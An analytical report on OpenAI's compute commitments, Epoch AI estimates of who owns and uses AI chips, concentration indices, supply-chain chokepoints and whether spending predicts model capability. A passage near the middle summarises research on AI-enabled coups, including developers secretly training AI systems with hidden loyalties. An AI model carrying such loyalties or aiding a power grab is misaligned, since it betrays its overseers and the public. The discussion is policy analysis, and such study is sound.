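Abilene is weaker evidence about the $300 billion contract than it seems. OpenAI described the 4.5 gigawatts it announced in July 2025 as additional to Abilene. The nearly finished campus shows that Oracle can complete a project of this size, but the contract depends mostly on newer sites such as Shackelford and one in New Mexico.

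The New Mexico site, called Project Jupiter, is late. In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice over energy delays (Wheatley, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, 2026). A company sends such a notice to claim that events outside its control excuse it from some of its obligations. According to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026), Oracle wanted to postpone lease and loan payments that could otherwise fall due before the data centre exists. A dispute like this can delay the computing power by months without changing the $300 billion headline figure.

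### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

OpenAI's total for all its compute has changed several times. In November 2025, Altman cited commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years for 30 gigawatts. In February 2026, the company's target was about $600 billion through 2030, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030*. Press reports in July put it at about $750 billion. In September, the Financial Times found a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 in a company presentation, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

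The shorter period could explain the entire fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. Suppose OpenAI planned to spend the $1.4 trillion over the eight years from 2026 to 2033. If it spent the same amount every year, it would spend $875 billion by the end of 2030. If it instead spent twice the first year's amount in the second year, three times that amount in the third, and so on, the first five years would account for 15/36 of the total, or about $583 billion. The February target is therefore consistent with an unchanged plan, although OpenAI presented it as a moderation.

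The two totals may also measure different things. At the reported Oracle price, renting 30 gigawatts for five years would cost about $2 trillion, more than the $1.4 trillion Altman gave for eight years. Either much of the capacity would arrive late in those eight years, or Altman's figure was closer to the cost of building the data centres, much of which OpenAI's partners would initially pay.

The rise from $600 billion to $856 billion is harder to explain this way, because both totals run to 2030. Stan cautions that the February figure was for compute and the later one for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the 43% difference could come from the change in definition. But OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 also rose, from more than $280 billion to $350 billion. OpenAI would need more servers to support higher sales, so at least some of the increase in planned spending was probably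 a real change of plan.

The increase from $750 billion to $856 billion is the least informative. The press reported the larger figure in September, but it comes from a July presentation. The reports of $750 billion also date from July, so OpenAI may not have changed anything over the summer.

The first and last totals average almost the same amount per year, at $175 billion and $171 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025, about a fifth of either average. (The Indian Express gives $8 billion for the same year, which is probably the cash OpenAI spent minus its income.) Nearly all of the $856 billion is still a forecast.

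OpenAI expects to use less of its own cash even as the compute total rises. In May it forecast negative free cash flow of about $305 billion for 2026 to 2030, and by July it had lowered the figure to $278 billion. Stan attributes the change to partners financing much of the construction, though higher expected revenue would have the same effect.

### Nvidia's letter of intent

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which they would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. A letter of intent sets out what two companies hope to agree on and usually leaves both free to drop the main deal, though Lichtenberg (2025) described this one as a pledge.

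Nvidia described the deal more cautiously than the headlines suggested. In its next quarterly report, it called the arrangement "a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest", as Fintool quotes it. In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage, according to Roytburg (2025). In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment". When a reporter asked whether Nvidia would put that much into OpenAI's current funding round, he replied, "No, no, nothing like that", Fortune (2026) reported.

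Later that month, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced that Nvidia would actually invest $30 billion, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026), Huang said in March that the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public and this might be Nvidia's last chance to invest.

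Nvidia therefore invested 30% of the headline sum within about six months. That was $70 billion less than the letter's figure but still one of Nvidia's largest investments, so the letter was less reliable than a contract but more than empty publicity. The smaller sum doesn't mean that OpenAI will use fewer Nvidia chips. OpenAI announced new computing capacity from Nvidia together with the investment, and Oracle is about to install Nvidia racks at Shackelford.

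The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals total 26 gigawatts, close to the 30 gigawatts Altman described. If his $1.4 trillion total included these deals, it depended partly on a letter of intent and a term sheet, which covered 20 of the 26 gigawatts.

### How well a headline predicts capacity

The signed contracts have kept their size better than the letter of intent. Amazon's has more than tripled, and Oracle's and Microsoft's still appear at full value a year later. But this is weak evidence that the commitments will be met, because most of the payments are not yet due. A five-year contract that starts in 2027 can keep its face value through 2026 without anyone delivering or paying much. Long contracts may also be renegotiated. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*, Corey Quinn, an adviser on cloud spending, considers it almost certain that Anthropic and Amazon will renegotiate their ten-year contract,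 because plans more than three or four years ahead are largely guesswork.

An announced sum indicates the direction of a company's plans fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much computing power the company will have on a given date. Permits, power connections and chip deliveries are more useful for predicting the next year or two. In November 2026, they showed that the Abilene campus was nearly finished, a second campus was about to receive its first racks, and one in New Mexico was behind schedule. Together, these sites represent a large amount of compute for one lab but only a small part of the 30 gigawatts announced.

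The announcements are also limited evidence of racing, because OpenAI had not yet secured the money to pay for the $1.4 trillion it announced. Even an inflated figure could speed up a race, though, if a rival believed it and built more in response.

### Why both sides like a large number

Announcing a large purchase helps the buyer bargain, because a chip company that expects to sell OpenAI several gigawatts of chips has more reason to lower its price or reserve factory capacity than one that expects a small order. AMD went further and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. OpenAI therefore benefits, along with AMD's shareholders, when AMD's share price rises.

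The announcement can also help the buyer raise money. Investors who believe the buyer has secured scarce compute may expect it to grow faster, and their money then helps pay for that compute. An announcement that isn't binding when it comes out can therefore become partly true because it was made.

The seller gains through its share price. Oracle's shares rose about 36% the day after it reported the $455 billion RPO, long before most of the data centres existed. A higher share price helps a company that sells shares to pay for construction. To raise $20 billion, it must sell 200 million shares at $100 each but only 100 million at $200, so its existing owners keep a larger part of the company.

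These incentives can reverse when investors start to worry about the cost. OpenAI gave the lower figure of $600 billion while preparing for a stock-market listing, and the $856 billion figure comes from a presentation it prepared for a computing deal. Future shareholders may prefer the smaller number, and suppliers the larger one. But the figures are five months apart, so the difference could reflect a real change of plan rather than an attempt to suit each audience. Oracle's investors also seem to want something different from what they wanted in 2025. Its shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading on 20 November 2026, after a post that announced no new contract and mainly assured investors that Oracle could pay for the existing one.

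## Who owns the chips and what power ownership gives

Contracts and announcements show what companies have promised to buy, but not what share of the world's compute each one owns. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter gave slightly lower figures for the same five companies, about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show ownership becoming somewhat more concentrated, but the size of the change is uncertain because their end-of-2025 figures differ by about four percentage points, half of the larger estimated increase.

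### How Epoch estimates who owns the chips

Chip companies publish their revenue but not a full list of customers. Epoch uses revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each company sold, then divides the chips among owners. It assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's GPUs are harder to assign because Nvidia has many large customers.

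Nvidia told investors several times in 2024 and 2025 that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, most of them from 2024, and compares the result with each company's capex. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that Nvidia chips had become a smaller part of Meta's capex in 2025. That adjustment is sensible, but it makes the ownership estimates depend partly on the spending figures, so they are not an independent check on whether the spending went to chips.

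Epoch AI adds up different chips by comparing each one's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. In its *AI Chip Owners*, a million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. Peak speed is a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training, but memory and the connections between chips also matter for serving AI agents that work with long documents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026, but 73% of its capacity on an Epoch index for that kind of work. Google gets about four-fifths of its compute from TPUs, so its share would probably be smaller on that index. The index is also a theoretical estimate, and when Epoch checked it with one real model, a Blackwell system achieved about half the predicted output.

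Epoch also defines ownership loosely. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or lenders can seize the chips. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, and it counts a chip when the maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

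### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share. A market with a single owner scores 100², or 10,000, while one with ten equal owners scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives more weight to large owners, so the index rises if a big company takes share from a small one. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

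The holdings below are in millions of H100-equivalents, rounded from Epoch's estimates in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) and Epoch's newsletter.

| Owner | Holdings, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
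| Oracle | 1.1 | 5.5% | 30 |
| All others | 5.7 | 28.5% | 0–157 |

The five companies contribute about 1,230 points. The others add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and 157 if each is as large as Oracle, so the index is between about 1,230 and 1,390. Ownership is roughly as concentrated as in a market with seven or eight equal owners.

Errors in the estimates probably don't change the index much. Epoch's range for Google's TPUs is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and using either end changes the index by only about 100 points.

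The choice of market matters far more. A lab that wants to rent a million H100-equivalents can't get them from a hundred small owners. At the end of 2025, only the five companies in the table owned that many, and one of them, Meta, had no cloud division. Among the other four, the index is about 3,060, well above the American threshold. This calculation overstates how much a lab could rent, because it counts every chip these companies own, while Google says that only about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Ownership of all AI chips is moderately spread out, but very few companies can supply a frontier lab on their own.

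These shares can also change quickly. The total peak power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, so more than 60% of the stock was less than a year old. A company that owned 25% at the start of that year and bought nothing would have ended it with less than 10%. An owner must therefore keep spending to hold its share, even if it is not trying to overtake anyone. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) also finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

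Chip ownership may already have stopped becoming more concentrated. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's five largest customers still accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, but sales to its other customers grew faster.

### The labs that use the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a list of owners leaves out two of the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five frontier labs used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. Each estimate has a range that Epoch considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. The estimates are in millions of H100-equivalents.

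| Lab | Compute used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (the former xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch worked out how many chips that would power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor could have reasons to get that number wrong. Anthropic also reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, although 1.4 gigawatts would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's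 capacity. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to its frontier lab and how much to other uses, such as choosing which ads to show.

The five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The squares of their percentage shares of the world total add up to about 330, compared with at least 1,230 for the owners. The rest of the world's compute serves smaller AI companies, openly available models, recommendation systems and other uses. If those users are mostly small, AI compute is much less concentrated by use than by ownership.

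The result is very different when the frontier labs are measured only against one another. Their index is about 2,220, close to the five hyperscalers' 2,410 on the same measure. Five equal companies would score 2,000, so most of the labs' score comes from counting only five companies. The score shows that no single lab was far ahead in compute at the end of 2025.

Ownership and use can differ even more than this. If one company owns all the chips and rents them equally to ten labs, the index is 10,000 for ownership and 1,000 for use. If ten equal owners all rent to one lab, the figures are reversed. The single owner can threaten to cut labs off, while the single lab has all the compute but could lose part of it if an owner stops renting to it. Use is therefore the main guide to who can train the most capable model, while ownership and contracts help show who can stop the training.

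Use of compute is probably becoming more concentrated. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In an illustration from Epoch's newsletter, if the top two labs started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at that faster pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch doesn't expect this trend to continue automatically, because labs that already use most of the world's compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

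Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He forecasts that they will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that newer chips will be so much better that this half will provide more compute than everything installed before. But others would get the other half of the new chips, so the two companies could own or rent most of the total only if they took more than half of new capacity in 2028 or got better chips than everyone else.

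### Private owners and countries

Companies have also replaced governments and universities as the main owners of large AI systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that industry's share of the computing power in its dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to a summary that Human Progress quotes. The United States had about 75% of that computing power and China 15%.

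Epoch's records of GPU clusters cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. Part of the shift from 40% to 80% could have arisen because companies became more willing to publicise their machines, or governments less willing. But the shift is large, and it fits the hyperscalers' capital budgets, which few public research programmes could match.

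Other estimates put China's share from 5% to 30%, mainly because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. These figures describe where the chips are, including chips that foreign companies own. China had about 18% of the chips by number, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), but many of them were slow. An Oxford University count cited in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* put 39 of the world's roughly 130 AI computing hubs, or about 30%, in China, but it gave small and giant sites the same weight.

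Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet SpaceX is not among the five largest owners of AI compute, so the size of a company's largest data centre is a poor guide to its total compute. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

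By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Two months earlier, it covered more than 60 sites and about 27%, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch had been expanding its coverage, so the increase doesn't show that compute was moving into fewer large sites. China had three of the top 60 sites.

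### Would one refusal stop a frontier lab?

The supply chain is more concentrated further from the data centre. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and Google had designed almost 4 million of the rest. Their shares alone give chip design a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of about 4,600.

Nvidia, AMD and the hyperscalers all depend on a small number of factories and packaging lines run by the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to Heffernan (2026), in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*. Packaging joins the processor to its memory, and it can limit supply by itself. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. An Epoch AI study listed in its *Data Insights* found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors, limited AI chip production in 2025.

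TSMC in turn needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, so the concentration index for this market is 10,000, the highest possible.

ASML has only indirect power over a frontier lab, because it sells machines to chipmakers such as TSMC rather than to labs. If it stopped supplying TSMC, the existing machines would keep working for some time but would eventually fail without ASML's parts and service. The resulting chip shortage would affect every lab that uses TSMC's chips. TSMC could stop a chip designer much faster, but it couldn't easily stop OpenAI alone, because it makes chips for Nvidia and doesn't control who eventually rents them.

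Nvidia is closer to the labs. It could refuse to sell to a cloud company that serves a particular lab, but the lab's existing chips would still run. The lab could also look for AMD, Google or Amazon chips, although it would have to adapt its software and find a supplier with enough to spare. The world's compute is growing so quickly that a lab limited to its present chips would fall behind within a year or two, though it wouldn't have to close.

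A cloud provider can act directly against one lab by ending its contract. The lab would lose those servers and might have to stop a training run or turn away customers while it moved. This would be most dangerous for a lab with one dominant supplier during a shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several clouds, so losing one would probably hurt either company badly but not stop it. Several large suppliers acting together could stop either company, but they would lose the rent, and competition authorities would have good reason to investigate.

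Governments can make many suppliers refuse to sell to a buyer at once. The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best chips, including the B200 and B300, to China. Nvidia's deliveries to China fell 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000 accelerators, in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Huawei supplied 572,000, and nine of the eleven Chinese chip makers that IDC tracks increased their deliveries. Beijing also contributed to Nvidia's decline by encouraging buyers to use Chinese chips.

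Chinese companies replaced some of the missing chips with less powerful ones. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an Epoch estimate that Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 series. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that 26% of the chips from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. ASML doesn't ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, which makes the gap harder to close. Even so, a refusal to sell, backed by several governments, has slowed Chinese AI companies without stopping them.

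### From owning chips to excluding others

People worry about concentrated compute because it could give its owners too much power. One version of the argument has three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: a company that owns enough chips can keep others from using them, this gives it market power, and market power in such an important technology eventually becomes political power.

A company can exclude others only from chips that it is free to withdraw. Some tenants have long contracts that protect them, but a tenant on 90 days' notice has little protection. The owner also loses rent when it withdraws chips. Google has about a quarter of the world's compute, and could in principle take back the half of its share that serves its cloud business. This would withhold about 12% of the world total, and Google would lose many customers to Microsoft and Amazon.

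The threat is more serious for new capacity than for chips under contract, because an owner can favour its own lab when allocating the next shipment without breaking a promise. Such a decision is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage.

### From exclusion to market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices above costs without losing too many customers. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst quoted by Network World, says it is hard to ignore the hyperscalers' influence over "pricing, terms, and availability" when buyers have no other choice.

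In a standard economic model by Antoine Augustin Cournot, companies choose how much to supply and the market then sets the price. The companies' average margin, the share of the price above the cost of supplying one more unit, is *H*/*ε*, where *H* is the concentration index divided by 10,000 and *ε* is the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If *ε* is 1, an index of 1,230 gives a margin of about 12%, and an index of 3,060 gives about 31%. A large owner can therefore earn a good deal from concentration without refusing to supply anyone.

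The model assumes identical products and independent companies, but chips differ, and hyperscalers hold shares in some of the labs that rent from them. Nobody has a good estimate of *ε* for frontier labs. If the labs hardly buy less compute when its price rises, margins could be much higher.

Epoch's newsletter reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. It attributed the increase to tight supply and named OpenAI's and Anthropic's expansion as the likely cause. Market power would also be expected to raise prices, but a shortage can do so even in a market with hundreds of sellers. Better evidence of market power would be high margins that persist after chips become plentiful, or an owner that leaves chips idle while customers are waiting.

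### From market power to political power

Like a large oil company or bank, an AI company with market power can pay for lobbying. The stronger concern about AI is that compute could replace some of the people whose cooperation political power has always required. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, makes this argument. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and specialists to plan, and those people could refuse. If AI systems became able to do their work, a small group could need far fewer of them.

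The report describes three ways this might happen. A leader could deploy AI workers loyal to the leader rather than to the law. A developer could secretly train an AI system to serve someone's interests, and the secret loyalty could remain as governments adopted the system. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities that help with a coup, such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The people involved could be the leaders of an AI company, a head of state or military officers.

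Owning compute matters in this argument because chips limit how many copies of an AI system can work at once. Suppose two groups have the same model, but one can run a million copies and the other a thousand. The group with more copies could investigate more opponents, test more plans and attack more computer networks. If its extra compute also let it build better models sooner, its advantage could grow. This concern applies even if no company owns most of the world's chips, as long as one has a large enough lead in capability, keeps it secret and uses it quickly.

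A company's ability to seize power is hard to judge from its share of the chips. Google owns about three times the compute that OpenAI uses, but that doesn't make it three times as able to seize power. Its staff, customers and shareholders would all have to go along with an attempt or fail to notice it, and today's AI systems can't replace them.

### How far the replies answer the concern

Labs can rent compute instead of owning it. OpenAI became the largest user of compute in Epoch's estimates by renting, so chip ownership has not kept newcomers out of frontier AI. That access may not last, because an owner might stop renting out chips once using them for its own AI became more profitable. Renting would also do little to prevent a coup by a lab that had rented enough compute.

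Competition between owners offers better protection. If Google refused a customer, Microsoft would have a reason to accept it, and if one company's AI began attacking public institutions, its competitors would have systems that could help defend the institutions. But that works only if the competitors are close behind and know what is happening. A group with exclusive access to a new ability would try to hide it.

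Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful AI methods take a long time to change society, because companies and public bodies must first build useful products, check that they are safe, and reorganise their work around them. In this view, owning the most chips would not soon give anyone control of a ministry or an army, and others would have years to respond. The argument is strongest for ordinary businesses and public services, and weaker for a group that wants to misuse AI, because it can skip the safety checks that slow everyone else.

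Military use gives some support to both sides. US forces used the Maven targeting system in strike missions against 13,000 targets in 38 days in 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited by Heffernan. An AI system can therefore become important to a war. But the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, so it had about nine years to build the system and get people used to using it.

A state can also overrule the owners by banning exports, seizing property or refusing to buy from a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging the decision in court in October 2026, according to Heffernan. The case shows that a government can constrain a company while still being subject to the courts.

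The state's power over companies is a good reason not to fear that a company will rule over a government, but a head of state could still use the companies' compute to escape control by courts and voters. That danger could be greater if the state had to take over only five companies instead of five hundred.

Governments already treat the location and ownership of compute as a political matter. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. GZERO Media cites an estimate that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. By one estimate, European independence in cloud computing and AI would cost almost $600 billion over ten years. These efforts show that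 governments fear dependence on foreign suppliers, though governments may overestimate how much political power those suppliers have.

### Concentration also makes regulation easier

The features that make compute useful to a powerful owner also make it useful to regulators. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024) point out that large amounts of compute are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms. A big data centre needs a building, cooling and a power connection, while an algorithm can be copied onto a memory stick. The essential chips and machines also come from only a few companies. Governments could use these features to find out who is training very large models, direct compute towards public purposes, or enforce a limit on dangerous training.

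Concentration makes AI compute easier to regulate and inspect. By Epoch's numbers, a rule that applied to five American companies would reach about 71% of the world's AI compute, and inspectors could cover an estimated 44% by visiting 86 sites. They would have little chance of inspecting the same chips if those were spread over a hundred thousand offices. Concentration would also help companies carry out a binding agreement to slow down, because each would have fewer competitors to check.

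But the remaining 29% is equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s. Epoch estimates that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A rule that covered only the five hyperscalers would therefore leave plenty of compute for a determined developer. Smuggling can also matter, even when it hardly changes a country's share. Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate, with great uncertainty, that smugglers sent more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024. That number is close to the 103,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used in total at the end of 2023, although many of the smuggled chips may have been A100s, which are slower than H100s.

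Regulators would also depend on the companies they were regulating. A government that runs its own services on Microsoft's and Amazon's servers may hesitate to shut them down, and it may need their engineers to explain what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute could themselves concentrate power or invade privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that try to keep AI in a few hands, because a failure or abuse at one of those companies could affect everyone. A requirement to report large training runs creates less of this risk than a licence that only the five largest owners could realistically obtain.

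## Whether the biggest spenders have the best models

The companies that spend the most on AI infrastructure do not always have the most capable models. In September 2026, Amazon had the largest budget but no model near the top, while Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, shared first place with OpenAI.

Comparing companies fairly requires a single measure of capability at a single date. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that predicts a model's result from its general capability. Harder benchmarks provide more information about strong models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, measured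 by the time a person would need.

The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. For the four largest spenders, the table shows the capex forecast current on that date. OpenAI's figure is the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says it has committed to spend on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's is its compute bill for six months. The third column shows Epoch's estimates of the compute each frontier lab used, in millions of H100-equivalents.

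| Company | Spending, $ billion | Compute used by its lab, December 2025 | Best-scoring model | ECI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 (2026 capex) | No estimate | Nova Pro, from 2024 | 123.9 (111.1–126.6) |
| Alphabet | 195–205 (2026 capex) | 1.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) |
| Microsoft | 175 (2026 capex) | No estimate | Phi-4, from 2024 | 131.0 (125.3–132.4) |
| Meta | 130–145 (2026 capex) | 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) |
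| OpenAI | about 50 (2026 compute) | 1.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Anthropic | 8.9 (compute, first half of 2026) | 1.2 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No comparable figure | 0.6 | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) |

Among the first six companies, the ranking by spending is almost the reverse of the ranking by score. The comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because the newest Amazon and Microsoft models in the data date from December 2024 and don't show what either company could build now. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

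The labs' compute is a better guide to model quality than their parent companies' capex. The two labs at the top of the index ranked first and third in compute, and the two at the bottom ranked fourth and fifth. The rank correlation between compute and score is 0.6 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). With only five labs, a match at least this close would happen by chance about one time in six, so the correlation is weak evidence that more compute produces a better model.

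### How much the ranking depends on the test

Scores from different versions of an index can't be compared. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, but 51 in September, because Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder. Epoch's scores also change slightly, because Epoch recalculates them all together when new results arrive.

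Meta's rank depends heavily on the index. It ranked eighth in Epoch's September data, behind four American and three Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on 4 September, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI. The ranks differ partly because Artificial Analysis had tested a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3. The two organisations also choose and weight their tests differently.

The rankings also change quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after the date of Epoch's data, and it tied with Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.1 on the September version of the Artificial Analysis index. Google looked weak in early September partly because its best-scoring model came from Flash, its cheaper line. By November, Google was competing for first place. *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, from PYMNTS, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken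 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra took second place about a week later.

### What happened to Meta's and Amazon's money

Meta spent $72.2 billion on capex in 2025, several times what OpenAI spent on compute. In March 2026, The Decoder wrote that Meta had seen no concrete results from its AI investments and had fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta's models have improved a great deal since then. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 11.6 points below the best model then available on Epoch's index. In August 2026, Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 points below the best. Spending on infrastructure may have helped, but Meta also reorganised its AI work and hired leading researchers at great expense, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from people and how much from chips.

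Only some of Meta's chips were available for that work. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Those systems can earn Meta money without improving Muse Spark's score.

Amazon's case is different because some of its spending contributes to Anthropic's models. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and housed much of Anthropic's compute. Those chips would be about two-fifths of Epoch's estimate of all the compute Anthropic used. Since Amazon also profits from Anthropic's success, a low score for Amazon's own models does not show that its investment has failed.

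The same applies to Microsoft and Oracle, which supply much of OpenAI's compute. A ranking of capex measures who pays for the data centres, which can be a different company from the one with the staff and methods to build the best models in them. Anthropic and OpenAI have built the top-scoring models mostly on rented chips.

### Why the link is loose

Serving customers uses much of a lab's compute, even if the lab has no advertising or retail business. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and R&D. The final training run uses only a small part of the R&D compute; in 2024, most of it went to experiments and other research. Two labs with equal budgets can therefore train very different models, depending on how many customers they serve and how good their experiments are.

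Spending also takes time to produce a model. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install chips after delivery, though it later cut this to weeks. Construction and power connections usually take much longer, and the lab must then train and test the model. Meta spent $86 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, but little of that can have contributed to the model it released in August. The 2026 budgets should be compared with models from 2027 or later.

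By then, a given amount of training compute will also produce a better model. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. After two years, a developer would need one-eighth as much compute if it halved every eight months, almost a third if it halved every 14 months, and about one twenty-eighth if it halved every five. The estimate used language models from 2012 to 2023, before labs began training models to reason at length, so the current rate could lie outside that range.

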